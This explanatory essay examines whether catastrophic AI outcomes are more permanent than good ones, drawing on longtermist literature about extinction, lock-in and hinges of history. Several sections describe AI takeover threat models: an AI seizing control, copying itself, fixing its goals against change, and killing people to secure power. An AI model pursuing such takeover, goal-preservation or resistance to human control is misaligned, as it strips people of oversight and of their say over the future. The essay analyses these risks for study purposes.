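# Are bad outcomes of the AI transition more permanent than good ones?

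## What is the claim that bad AI outcomes last and good ones do not?

Longtermism is the view that people should care particularly about how the far future goes, even thousands or billions of years from now. Some longtermists expect the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work, research and decision-making that humans do now, to shape that future more than any earlier event did. They disagree about which of its outcomes would last. One argument is that only the bad ones would, because a catastrophe could not be undone, whereas a success would leave the major decisions to later generations. If that is right, the present matters mainly for the losses that people can still prevent. The argument also bears on longtermists' debate over whether to use their money and effort soon or save them for later.

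Two imagined worlds show the contrast. In one, AI has taken over. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes how this might happen. An AI system of roughly human ability designs better versions of itself until it far exceeds people in almost every domain. Whatever its aims, more resources and fewer threats help it achieve them, so it has an incentive to seize control and kill or permanently suppress people. It can then monitor every part of society. It can also copy itself as easily as people copy software today, so it need never age or die. Its rule could last as long as civilisation does, and any people who survive do not get a second attempt.

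In the other world, the engineers succeeded, and advanced AI systems do what people intend. People there are safe from their AI systems but have hardly begun to decide what to do with them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) lists some decisions that could remain after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task about as well as a human. They include whether to create a permanent world government, what legal rights digital beings should have, and who may settle or own the resources of space. Any of these decisions could go well or badly, whatever happened during the transition.

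The argument from this contrast has four steps. The second step refers to a hinge, which is a time when a unit of effort can have an unusually large effect on the long-run future.

1. A catastrophic transition is permanent. If AI systems take over, or if everyone dies, no later generation can repair the damage.
2. A successful transition leaves later hinges. People still have to choose how to govern themselves and what to do with space, and those choices may matter as much as the transition did.
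3. So the present matters mostly for what it can lose. Later choices can undo a gain made now, and they cannot undo the catastrophe.
4. So effort should go early, into prevention.

Steps 1 and 2 are predictions. Step 3 also assumes that people today have little influence over how the later hinges go. But if the generation that divides up space inherits its institutions from the transition, then building those institutions well would do lasting good, and people today have something to gain as well as something to lose. Step 4 is the contested one. Later hinges can also support the opposite advice, which is to save, since resources kept for a later hinge might do more good there than they would today.

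The parts of this argument come from separate bodies of work on existential risk, lock-in and the hinge of history, and no single text is its standard source. Perhaps the closest statement of it is a comment by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen in an online discussion, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). "Extinction is forever", Mogensen wrote, whereas attempts to improve values and institutions are far more vulnerable to "wash-out", the fading of an action's effects over time. Mogensen made an exception for events that lock values in. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports a very similar intuition but doubts whether an intuition formed in today's world can be trusted at all about a world remade by superintelligence.

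MacAskill replied to Mogensen that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. He bases this estimate on personal judgement rather than a model. But if it is even roughly right, step 2 is in doubt, because much of the future would become fixed in worlds that avoid both disasters.

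Mogensen and Hutchinson were writing about extinction, whereas the AI argument is largely about takeover. If intelligent life dies out and nothing replaces it, the future is empty, and we don't need a theory of distant civilisations to know what that is like. After a takeover, as the Forethought essay points out, an AI civilisation would probably go on growing. To call that outcome bad for the long run, one has to believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one and would stay worse. Someone who thinks nobody can predict the quality of remote civilisations has no obvious reason to make an exception for this one. The wash-out intuition therefore supports step 2 but, if applied consistently, weakens step 1.

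### What "permanent" means

The bad outcome is usually called an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a threat either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing well. Because permanence is part of this definition, Step 1 would be trivially true if it were only the claim that existential catastrophes are permanent. It has to be a claim about particular events, for instance that a takeover, once complete, would never end. An outcome can be an existential catastrophe even if people survive. MacAskill and Assadi include the case where a misaligned AI creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

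Writers also have terms for good outcomes, though they use them less. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define existential risk in terms of expected value and pair it with "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good happening. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses their term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. On an expected-value definition, getting through a dangerous transition might qualify as a eucatastrophe, because it could enormously raise the expected value of the future even if it decided very little about the form that future takes. A success can therefore be very valuable without being final, and the asymmetry in the argument concerns only permanence.

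Lock-in is a wider notion that applies to good and bad outcomes alike. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses the word for a civilisation whose key aspects are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) instead defines it by prediction. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. These probabilities are those of a very well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so a feature can be locked in even if we don't know how it will turn out.

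Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that Ord's wording depends on who is supposed to be making the change. Suppose that people build a ruling AI that has the power to carry out certain reforms but dislikes them and never will. It is hard to say whether change is impossible in that world, but it is easy to predict that the reforms won't happen, so the world is locked in under the definition based on prediction. The three acknowledge that this definition has a drawback. It puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same class as the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

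Lock-in also attaches to features one at a time. A world can lock in its survival and leave its form of government undecided. I suspect

 that this accounts for some of the asymmetry's appeal, since extinction fixes every feature of the human future at once and a successful transition may fix only one or two.

MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term and instead uses "persistent path-dependence". An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's future, and predictably changes the expected value of that future. Forethought's essay gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of aligned superintelligence. Even if the winner's form of government changed many times, the far future might still be better or worse because of who won. This makes step 2 harder to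 establish, because it requires the changes after a success to erase the differences that the transition made, not just to continue.

Greaves and MacAskill give a more formal picture. Let *S* be the set of all fully detailed states the world could be in at a single moment, so that history is a path through *S*. A persistent state is a subset *A* of *S* such that, once the world is in *A*, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. People can have lasting effects if the world may soon settle into one of several persistent states that differ in value, and their actions now shift the odds between them.

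Human non-existence is their clearest example, because the chance that humanity would evolve a second time is tiny. They add that humanity's existence is also a persistent state, with a vast expected duration. The two states differ in how much their value can vary. A world without people or successors has roughly one value from then on, whereas worlds in which humanity survives range from miserable to near-perfect. The asymmetry is therefore the claim that the world could soon enter a persistent state of low value, but could not soon enter one of reliably high value. A success would only bring it into a state from which many different futures are still possible.

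### Exposed and secure futures

An open future, meaning one that is still undecided, is exposed if it could still end in permanent catastrophe. It is secure if permanent catastrophe is no longer possible and all that remains undecided is which good or mediocre form it will take.

If a civilisation stays exposed to the risk of permanent catastrophe, its future eventually stops being open. With a constant one per cent risk in each century, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more generally that a society with some fixed yearly probability of entering a stable state should expect to end up in one. Ben Millwood, in a comment on Hutchinson's post, reasons similarly that preventing extinction today only delays it unless the risk later drops to a permanently very low level. Mogensen's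 comment contains the same concession, that survival becomes stable only if a dangerous period ends.

A future is secure only if something has already been locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. They suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A world with such institutions would still have later hinges, each a choice among tolerable outcomes. But its safety would last, so it is not strictly true of this world that good outcomes are impermanent. The claim better fits a world that is still exposed to catastrophe, but early prevention achieves less there because the next hinge may bring the same catastrophe back. The argument therefore faces an awkward trade-off, because a success that makes more of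 the future secure increases the value of prevention but reduces the asymmetry between bad and good outcomes.

### Parfit's hinge and the two worldviews behind it

The talk of hinges goes back to the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "We live during the hinge of history." In 1984, Parfit had already called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In 2015, he told an Oxford audience that the period was critical because "we could blow it, we could end it". He thought the danger would be less acute once people had spread to other planets.

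MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, observes that Parfit asserted the claim in writing without arguing for it, and makes it more precise with a measure called influentialness, the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources at a given time rather than investing it. Influentialness depends partly on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have redirected the whole human future but had no way of knowing so, they lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. The later hinges of step 2 therefore compete with the present only if the people alive then can recognise and act on them.

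MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might lead someone to Parfit's claim. The Time of Perils view takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who pictured civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves before they learn to restrain it. Some survive this period and others perish. On this view, the present is a hinge only if the risk is unusually high now and people can reduce it. If the risk stayed high forever, there would be little future to save. The Value Lock-In view, which MacAskill associates most closely with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that AI that surpasses humans will let the agents of that time maintain their values indefinitely. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the challenge posed by such AI is probably the last humanity will ever face, "whether we succeed or fail".

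The asymmetry argument takes the idea of a permanent takeover from the Value Lock-In view, and the idea of a success that leaves most questions for later from the Time of Perils view. These ideas are hard to reconcile. Even Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century, treats lock-in as a weak point of that case in *Weak point in “most important century”*. And if AI does make lasting control possible, it presumably does so for everyone. A system that could keep its own goals for millions of years could also uphold a human constitution for that long. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore have to explain why people who could make their success permanent would choose not to.

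## How permanent would an AI catastrophe be?

Step 1 of the argument groups together disasters that would cause different losses. Extinction would end the human species. An AI takeover would end human control of the future, perhaps without killing everyone, and a dictatorship run with AI would end most people's say in it. Any of these losses could last, but step 1 also requires the world to stay much worse than it would otherwise have been, which is harder to show.

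### Extinction and what might follow it

Human extinction would be permanent, but another civilisation might eventually replace ours. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would develop high intelligence, a culture that accumulates knowledge, and advanced technology. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so before the Earth became uninhabitable. If no species did, or if all life on Earth had died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would mostly affect who occupies this part of the universe, and to a lesser degree whether anyone does.

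MacAskill suggests that preventing extinction might therefore be worth about 75 per cent less than people would otherwise think. This figure comes from rounding the first probability down to 50 per cent, which gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that nobody replaces humans and a 0.75 chance that someone does. If a human-led future has expected value *V* and a replacement would be just as good, the expected loss from extinction is *V* − 0.75*V* = 0.25*V*.

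The assumption of equal value matters as much as the probabilities do. MacAskill offers it as a principle of indifference for people who doubt that anyone can predict how good distant civilisations would be. If a replacement would be worth *r* times as much as a human-led future, extinction reduces expected value by (1 − 0.75*r*)*V*. The loss is 62.5 per cent of *V* when *r* is one half and zero when *r* is four thirds. If *r* is higher still, extinction would raise the expected value of the future. The calculation also makes no adjustment for delay, so a civilisation that begins in 200 million years counts as much as one that exists today.

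Mogensen doubts the first probability. In Tremlett's symposium, he cited Powell's *Contingency and Convergence* for reasons to think that evolution would be unlikely to produce a technological culture like ours again. If he is right and the chance is close to zero, only the aliens could replace us, and the loss from extinction is half of *V* instead of a quarter. MacAskill also qualifies the argument in a footnote to the Forethought essay, where he says that the most likely ways for intelligent life to end would also threaten the Earth's long-term habitability. The replacement argument therefore works best for something like an engineered pandemic, which could kill every human and leave most other animals unharmed.

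The figure for aliens draws on a model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The model describes "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until another such civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can begin in space that an older one holds, so there is a deadline for starting one. This deadline would explain why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe. In the model, grabby civilisations hold a third to a half of the universe, on average, by the time a new one begins. Nobody has seen any such region, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that these aliens, if they exist, must expand very fast. The model makes rival settlers plausible, but it rests on humans' early appearance and the lack of sightings. MacAskill's 50 per cent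 is a judgement informed by work of this kind, but does not follow directly from the model.

The future would be empty only after total extinction, meaning the end of all intelligent life that comes from Earth, including its AI systems. MacAskill thinks this is unlikely. In March 2025, he told the symposium that there was perhaps a 1 to 5 per cent chance this century of an event that kills humans and most other mammals, after which technological intelligence never evolves again and the remaining life dies out within a billion years or so. In May 2026, replying to Hutchinson, he gave a chance of under 1 per cent that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation.

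The 2026 estimate is lower even though it seems to cover more outcomes, including life surviving on Earth but never leaving. MacAskill derived neither figure, so the difference may mean little. A commenter, Jari, asked whether he had allowed for mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Jari also pointed out that the next 75 years could bring other technologies that make it much easier to destroy the world. Both are fair challenges to a figure below 1 per cent. Mirror life that destroyed most animals and plants, for example, would also remove many of the species that might replace us.

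Estimates of the risk of total extinction also depend on whether people count AI successors as surviving life. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the Forethought essays with MacAskill, put the risk at much less than 1 per cent this century, because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left "only charred ruins" and no surviving AI. Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a moratorium on AI development, put it at about 90 per cent without a moratorium. He thought that AI successors would probably not count as life or matter morally. The two may well disagree about how dangerous AI is, but if AI systems killed everyone and then spread across the galaxy, they would also disagree about whether that was extinction. Colbourn would say it was, and Moorhouse would say it was not.

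### Takeover changes who steers the future

Because an AI civilisation would probably keep growing after a takeover, MacAskill argued in his reply to Hutchinson that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future" rather than whether there will be a long-term future. Others would also be unlikely to replace the AI civilisation later. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay that the AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens from settling the region, and it could presumably stop any new species on Earth from competing with it.

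The loss from a takeover therefore depends almost entirely on how good the AI civilisation would be. If it is worth *a* times as much as a human-led future, the loss is (1 − *a*)*V*, leaving aside what happens to the people alive at the time. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the earlier one for extinction, for four possible values of the successor, assuming that the AI civilisation is certain to last and that some other successor to humans has a 75 per cent chance of appearing.

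| Value of the successor compared with a human-led future | Loss from extinction without AI takeover | Loss from AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worthless | 100% | 100% |
| Half as good | 62.5% | 50% |
| Equally good | 25% | None |
| One third better | None | A gain of 33% |

How much a takeover harms the long-term future depends on how good the AI civilisation would be compared with other possible successors. Someone who applies the principle of indifference to every successor should think that a takeover does it no harm. Suppose instead that a new species or an alien civilisation would be as good as ours, while the AI civilisation would be worthless. A pandemic that killed everyone would then destroy a quarter of *V*, and a takeover would destroy all of it, because the AI systems would occupy the space that a better successor could have used. On those assumptions, a takeover would be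 four times as bad for the long-term future as extinction by pandemic, even if it spared every human.

There are some reasons to expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human-led one. David Manheim, another participant in the symposium, thought the most likely default was that AI without sentience would convert everything to some arbitrary purpose. Many people would give no value to a civilisation in which nothing can feel, however long it lasted. Even a conscious AI civilisation might care about the wrong things. The takeovers people fear involve systems that training has left with badly wrong aims, whereas a human-led future would at least begin with beings who care about one another.

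This makes it reasonable to expect an AI civilisation to be worse on average, but we can't infer from it how much worse. MacAskill suspects most of his readers share this expectation. They might add that human-led futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-led ones. He replies that human-led futures probably still vary greatly in value, so a poor one could be worse than a fairly good AI-led one.

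AI-led futures could vary too. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill mentioned the rarely pursued aim of making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future than it otherwise would, even if it kills everyone. This aim would be pointless if every takeover led to the same result. An AI civilisation might revise its values, or several systems with different values might divide the territory between them. Humans could therefore lose control permanently while the value of the future was still undecided.

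### Would humans survive a takeover?

If AI disempowers humanity, MacAskill puts the chance that the species survives past 2100 at more than 50 per cent and "maybe" 80 per cent or more. His main reason, given in the discussion under Hutchinson's post, is that keeping people alive would take very few resources. All of current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the resources in the solar system, and the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. A superintelligent AI would not need to kill everyone to gain power, so humans could survive if a few of the AI systems cared very slightly about keeping some of them alive, perhaps out of nostalgia, to honour a promise, or to run experiments on them.

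MacAskill recommended Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* as probably the best treatment of the question, though he is more optimistic. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates about a 25 per cent chance that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction, meaning that it causes the death of every human within 300 years. The expected death toll is about half of the people alive at the time of the takeover.

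Most of the 25 per cent comes from the side effects of industrial growth. AI systems that expanded industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, which would kill humans. Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction by this route at 15 per cent. About 4 per cent comes from AI systems whose goals include killing people, and about 5 per cent from the violence of the takeover.

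The industrial figure is no higher because sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AI systems well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very weak wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough. The notes put the chance that such a wish exists at about 85 per cent, and the chance that it would fail to protect people at about 20 per cent. It could fail because the AI is too impatient to accept any delay, because several AI systems are racing one another and cannot coordinate, or because the AI never acts on such a minor priority. Together these figures give roughly a 70 per cent chance that a weak wish exists and is enough to protect people.

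A commenter on the notes accepted this reasoning but gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would care even a little. The commenter argued that training would have to go very well to instil real concern for humans, and that if it had gone that well, there would probably have been no takeover. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 per cent cuts the 70 per cent figure to about 12 per cent. The estimate of human survival therefore depends heavily on a single guess about what a misaligned AI would want, which nobody has a good way to check in advance.

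MacAskill met similar objections. Tristan Katz, commenting on Hutchinson's post, found the arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction quite compelling. Another commenter, Linch, largely agreed with MacAskill but expected either under 5 per cent or over 95 per cent of people to die. On that view, an average of 50 per cent would mean roughly even odds that almost everyone or almost no one dies.

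The difference between these estimates matters a great deal to the people alive at the time, but much less to step 1. The time until MacAskill's date of 2100 and the notes' 300 years are both short compared with the future that longtermists have in mind. Redwood Research also expects the long-term future to be much less good after a takeover whether or not humans survive, because people would no longer decide what happened to the resources of space.

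### Why a takeover would be hard to undo

If people survived, they might hope to regain control later. Human regimes have often fallen because a ruler died, the next generation wanted something else, or soldiers refused to fire. An AI regime might have none of these weaknesses.

An AI that took power could copy itself, so it would never have to die. It would also have a reason to keep its goals fixed, because a later version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. It could keep its original version and compare each new one with it, whereas human founders cannot come back to check what their successors have done with their ideas. And it could use robots and other AI systems as its army and police, so it would not depend on people who might change sides.

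New inventions and foreign rivals have also brought down regimes. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that both threats could disappear. Civilisation may eventually discover nearly every possible technology, after which no invention could upset the balance of power. And if one power controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals.

All this assumes that the takeover is complete. Before then, people might still be able to reverse it, but that is also when an AI has most reason to kill them. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes this point: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The Redwood notes likewise suggest that an AI without total dominance might exterminate most people to keep its power. Humans are most likely to survive if they pose no threat, but then they are unlikely to win back control.

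It remains uncertain whether the AI systems themselves would keep the same goals for millions of years. Karnofsky conceded that his case for such stability was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later developed the case at length with Finnveden and Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*, but it still concerns only what would be technically possible. No one has observed a society that stayed stable for even a small part of that time.

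### A dictatorship run with AI

A small group of people could also use obedient AI systems to rule everyone else. The outcome could be terrible even though the AI did what someone intended.

Such a regime could use many of the same means to stay in power. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, and then put a copy in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. If nobody outside interfered, that regime could last indefinitely. A dictator might not even need to watch the population, because most new minds would probably be AI systems whose designers could make them loyal.

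A ruler would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Resistance could therefore become hopeless well before permanent rule is technically possible.

Hutchinson gives a reason to doubt that a dictatorship would be permanent. Technological breakthroughs have often shifted the balance of power, and the AI transition would bring them unusually fast. A regime that seemed secure at the start of the transition might lose its advantage before the end. A dictatorship in a single country would be even less secure, because it would last only if it came to dominate other countries or could always defend its share of the world. A commenter called Bella suggested that a dictator might also hand more and more control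 to AI in order to stay in power, which would make an AI takeover more likely. A takeover would end the dictatorship but leave people no better off.

A dictator could also change course. MacAskill accepts that one might give up power or reflect carefully on how to use it, so a global dictatorship would not have to settle the future immediately. But he thinks both are less likely than in a free society, because a dictator need never hear an opposing argument and the people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Recovery is therefore more likely than after extinction, though it may depend on one person's character.

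### Outcomes worse than extinction

The worst possible futures contain vast amounts of suffering, and longtermists call the risks of such futures "s-risks". Permanence matters most for these futures because each century of them loses more value than a century of extinction. If a good future would add *v* of value per century and a terrible one would subtract *d*, then extinction loses *v* per century relative to the good future, and the terrible future loses *v* + *d*.

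The difference is greater for people who do not regard creating happy lives as a benefit. Michael St Jules defended a view of this kind in Tremlett's symposium. If the happy people who would have lived do not count as a loss, the harm of extinction consists mostly of the deaths themselves and does not grow over time, whereas the harm of a future full of suffering grows for as long as that future lasts. Someone with this view could care a great deal about whether suffering is permanent and little about whether extinction is.

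Such a future could come about in several ways. MacAskill thinks a global dictator would be more likely to do something like torture enemies for entertainment than an average person with the same power. The Redwood notes consider an AI that harms people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, and an AI whose training leaves it with distorted preferences about humans, since humans feature so heavily in what it learned from. Those preferences could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, but probably much less bad than if an AI deliberately maximised suffering.

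People disagree about which of these dangers to take most seriously. Hutchinson thinks the strongest arguments for worrying about s-risks involve a failure to align AI, rather than humans holding power. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in another Forethought essay that threats between groups with different values could make otherwise promising futures "worse than extinction". If so, avoiding a takeover would not rule out the worst outcomes. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in the symposium, tends to give s-risks a low priority because he expects suffering to be a very small part of what our descendants do with their energy. He was less sure about extreme cases, because maximal suffering seemed to him worse than maximal pleasure seemed good.

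Futures full of suffering may be harder to sustain than an empty one. Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, but suffering continues only if someone keeps producing it, either because they want it or because it is a by-product of something else they want. A sadistic ruler might lose interest over a million years, and a by-product might disappear once someone found a better process. This gives only some hope that the suffering would end, because a ruler who could make their own preferences permanent might choose to keep the cruel ones.

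### Which outcomes meet the first premise?

Total extinction fits step 1 best, because it would last without anyone maintaining it. But AI is unlikely to cause it, because AI systems that killed everyone would probably survive. If humans alone died out from another cause, the loss to our species would be certain, but the loss to the wider future would depend on who came next.

Takeover, the case that matters most to the argument, meets the premise if two further conditions hold: the AI systems keep control, and what they build stays worse than what people would have built. Lasting control is plausible once a takeover is complete. It is also reasonable to expect that the result would stay worse, but this requires predicting the values of a civilisation in the very distant future.

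A dictatorship is permanent only if the ruler, or the ruler's values, outlast every chance of reform. The same is true of most futures worse than extinction, so neither is permanent by definition. But a future worse than extinction could be so bad that even a modest chance of its lasting forever might matter more than the near-certainty that an extinct species will not return.

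## Would a successful transition leave the future open?

Bostrom says superintelligence is probably our last challenge, "whether we succeed or fail", which seems to contradict step 2's claim that major decisions would remain after a success. The Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted the remark when it announced *Superintelligence*, and summarised some of his reasoning. The fate of many animal species now depends more on people than on the animals, and our fate would likewise depend more on a superintelligence than on us. We have the advantage of moving first, so Bostrom asks whether we can set the initial conditions well enough to survive.

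But "last challenge" is ambiguous. A superintelligence that did what people intended might solve every later problem for them and still let them choose what sort of society they wanted. Building it would then be the last problem people had to solve unaided, and step 2 could still be true. Step 2 fails only if success also settles what sort of society people will have. That might happen, because an AI that reliably follows people's orders could keep following them long after those people had died or changed their minds.

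### How an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely

Suppose most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution with a fixed purpose, such as keeping all major decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, or making sure people show reverence for a particular religion. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would let such an institution pursue almost any purpose of this kind for at least millions of years.

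The founders would begin by recording what they want, and a written text is not a very good way to do this. The Bible, for example, records too little of what its writers thought to show how they would resolve a dilemma created by modern technology. An AI could learn the founders' views in much more detail. They could discuss odd cases with it for years, until it could judge new ones much as they would. If whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a person's brain in software) becomes possible, the founders could also leave copies of themselves for later generations to consult.

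The founders would then give the AI the power to enforce those views. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that the AI could run the country. Alternatively, the founders could design every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to consult the central AI when its meaning is unclear. These military and police AIs would also stop anyone from building others that were not bound by the constitution.

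Stored data can decay, so the institution would keep several copies of the AI and check them against one another. If errors in different copies are independent, the chance that most copies share an error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of storing a particular bit wrongly, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five. The same method works for calculations if several machines carry out each step and pass the most common answer on to the next. As a calculation of *w* steps gets longer, the hardware needed to keep it equally reliable grows only in proportion to log *w*. Errors are not independent if an earthquake destroys a whole data centre, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world and eventually into space.

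An AI that governs has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its values, even if the original version is stored perfectly. The institution could respond by restarting the original and asking for its opinion. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. But the original would need a briefing, which might influence its answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest starting several copies, telling them the facts in different orders and comparing their judgements. If the judgements differ, the order has probably affected them, and the copies can discuss the case or take a majority vote.

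If some argument still changed the values of every AI that heard it, the institution could keep its AI systems away from that argument. It could also forbid philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress to prevent new dilemmas. Values could therefore last even if open debate would change them.

The institution would also have to deal with opponents. Since AI systems would do all its essential work, people could not bring it down by refusing to cooperate. It would mainly need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into parts of space that it did not control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that even an extreme precaution, having one AI watch each person all the time, would be affordable. In 2022, renting computing power that was probably similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, and the price of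 computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. They expect much less surveillance to be enough. People might keep the right to change the system by voting, as long as they could not overthrow it by force.

This kind of lock-in depends on people being able to give an AI the goals they choose. A successful transition would largely provide that ability, so it would also give people the means to close off the future. Lock-in is in some ways less demanding than other uses of that ability. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and the institution could ban AI systems that were harder to control rather than compete with them. The founders might also accept an AI whose values were only close to theirs if the alternative was to trust many generations of successors.

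### How long could it last, and would anyone build it?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid. They are less certain about keeping an AI's goals fixed, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing altogether if it had to.

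Natural disasters would be a small threat to such a society. Ord puts the existential risk to humanity from them at about 1 in 10,000 each century, which would leave only a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mostly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sunlight plants need. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the air cleared.

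Lasting for trillions of years would be harder. The institution would have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might encounter aliens or physical events that nobody can now predict. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

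These are probabilities that such a society is feasible, not that anyone will build one. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution they could not redirect if they changed their minds. Step 2 is a prediction about what will happen, so it could be true even if permanent constitutions are possible.

Still, people might need a lot of stability just to stay safe. AI systems could think much faster than people, so many wars and shifts in power might happen within a single human lifetime. Leaders who only wanted to live out their lives in peace might therefore set up central enforcement of international agreements and constant checks on essential AI systems. Once these were in place, making them last many times longer might take few extra resources.

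### Permanence without a constitution

The future could also become fixed without any institution of this kind. If medicine ended ageing, or people could upload their minds, those who held power during the transition might never die. It is unclear how much difference this alone would make. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in other ways. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that replacing dead leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Immortality would therefore matter most for rulers who no longer faced threats from coups or foreign enemies.

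A society could also make its values permanent by designing its successors. The makers of AI systems would probably choose the preferences of most new minds, and parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older generations die and people with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, moral progress could stop even without a dictator, because each generation could design the next to share its values.

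People might fix their own values too. A believer could choose to become so certain of their religion that no evidence would ever change their mind. MacAskill worries that ordinary people might face social pressure to do something similar, such as making themselves unable to consider views their community finds abhorrent. A preference would be very hard to undo if it included the wish to keep it. Such changes would affect the far future mainly if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

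Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that some of these changes might together stabilise the world's values without anyone planning it. This would require people to be immortal and civilisation to have reached technological maturity, the point at which it has invented every major technology. People would also need to be able to give AI systems any goal cheaply, and those systems would have to be equally capable whatever their goals. No set of values would then give its holders much of an advantage, and no new invention or generation would change the balance.

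If space is settled, the initial owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely, because star systems may be defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to seize. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an attacker would have to cross an enormous distance, and that the defenders could surround their system with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy a ship arriving at close to the speed of light. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest. The owners might trade later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

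Permanent owners of star systems that were easier to defend than to attack could keep changing their minds about how to use them. Values might therefore remain open to change even though the distribution of power was fixed. But nobody could intervene if an owner did something terrible, so most of the means of correcting bad outcomes might be lost.

### How temporary power could become permanent

In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", each secure period gives leaders time to secure another twice as long. The idea applies to elected governments as well as dictatorships, and what they lock in could expand as it lasts longer. In the Forethought essay, he imagines a world that first commits to only a few minimal moral rules, which then lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

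Because each period is twice as long as the one before, a government that started with a 10-year period would have to get through only 17 of them to last more than a million years. If it had a 5 per cent chance of failing in each period, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of getting through all 17. If it had a 10 per cent chance of failing in each, its chance of getting through them all would be about 17 per cent. But a constant risk for each period is a generous assumption, because the risk per year would have to halve every time the period doubled.

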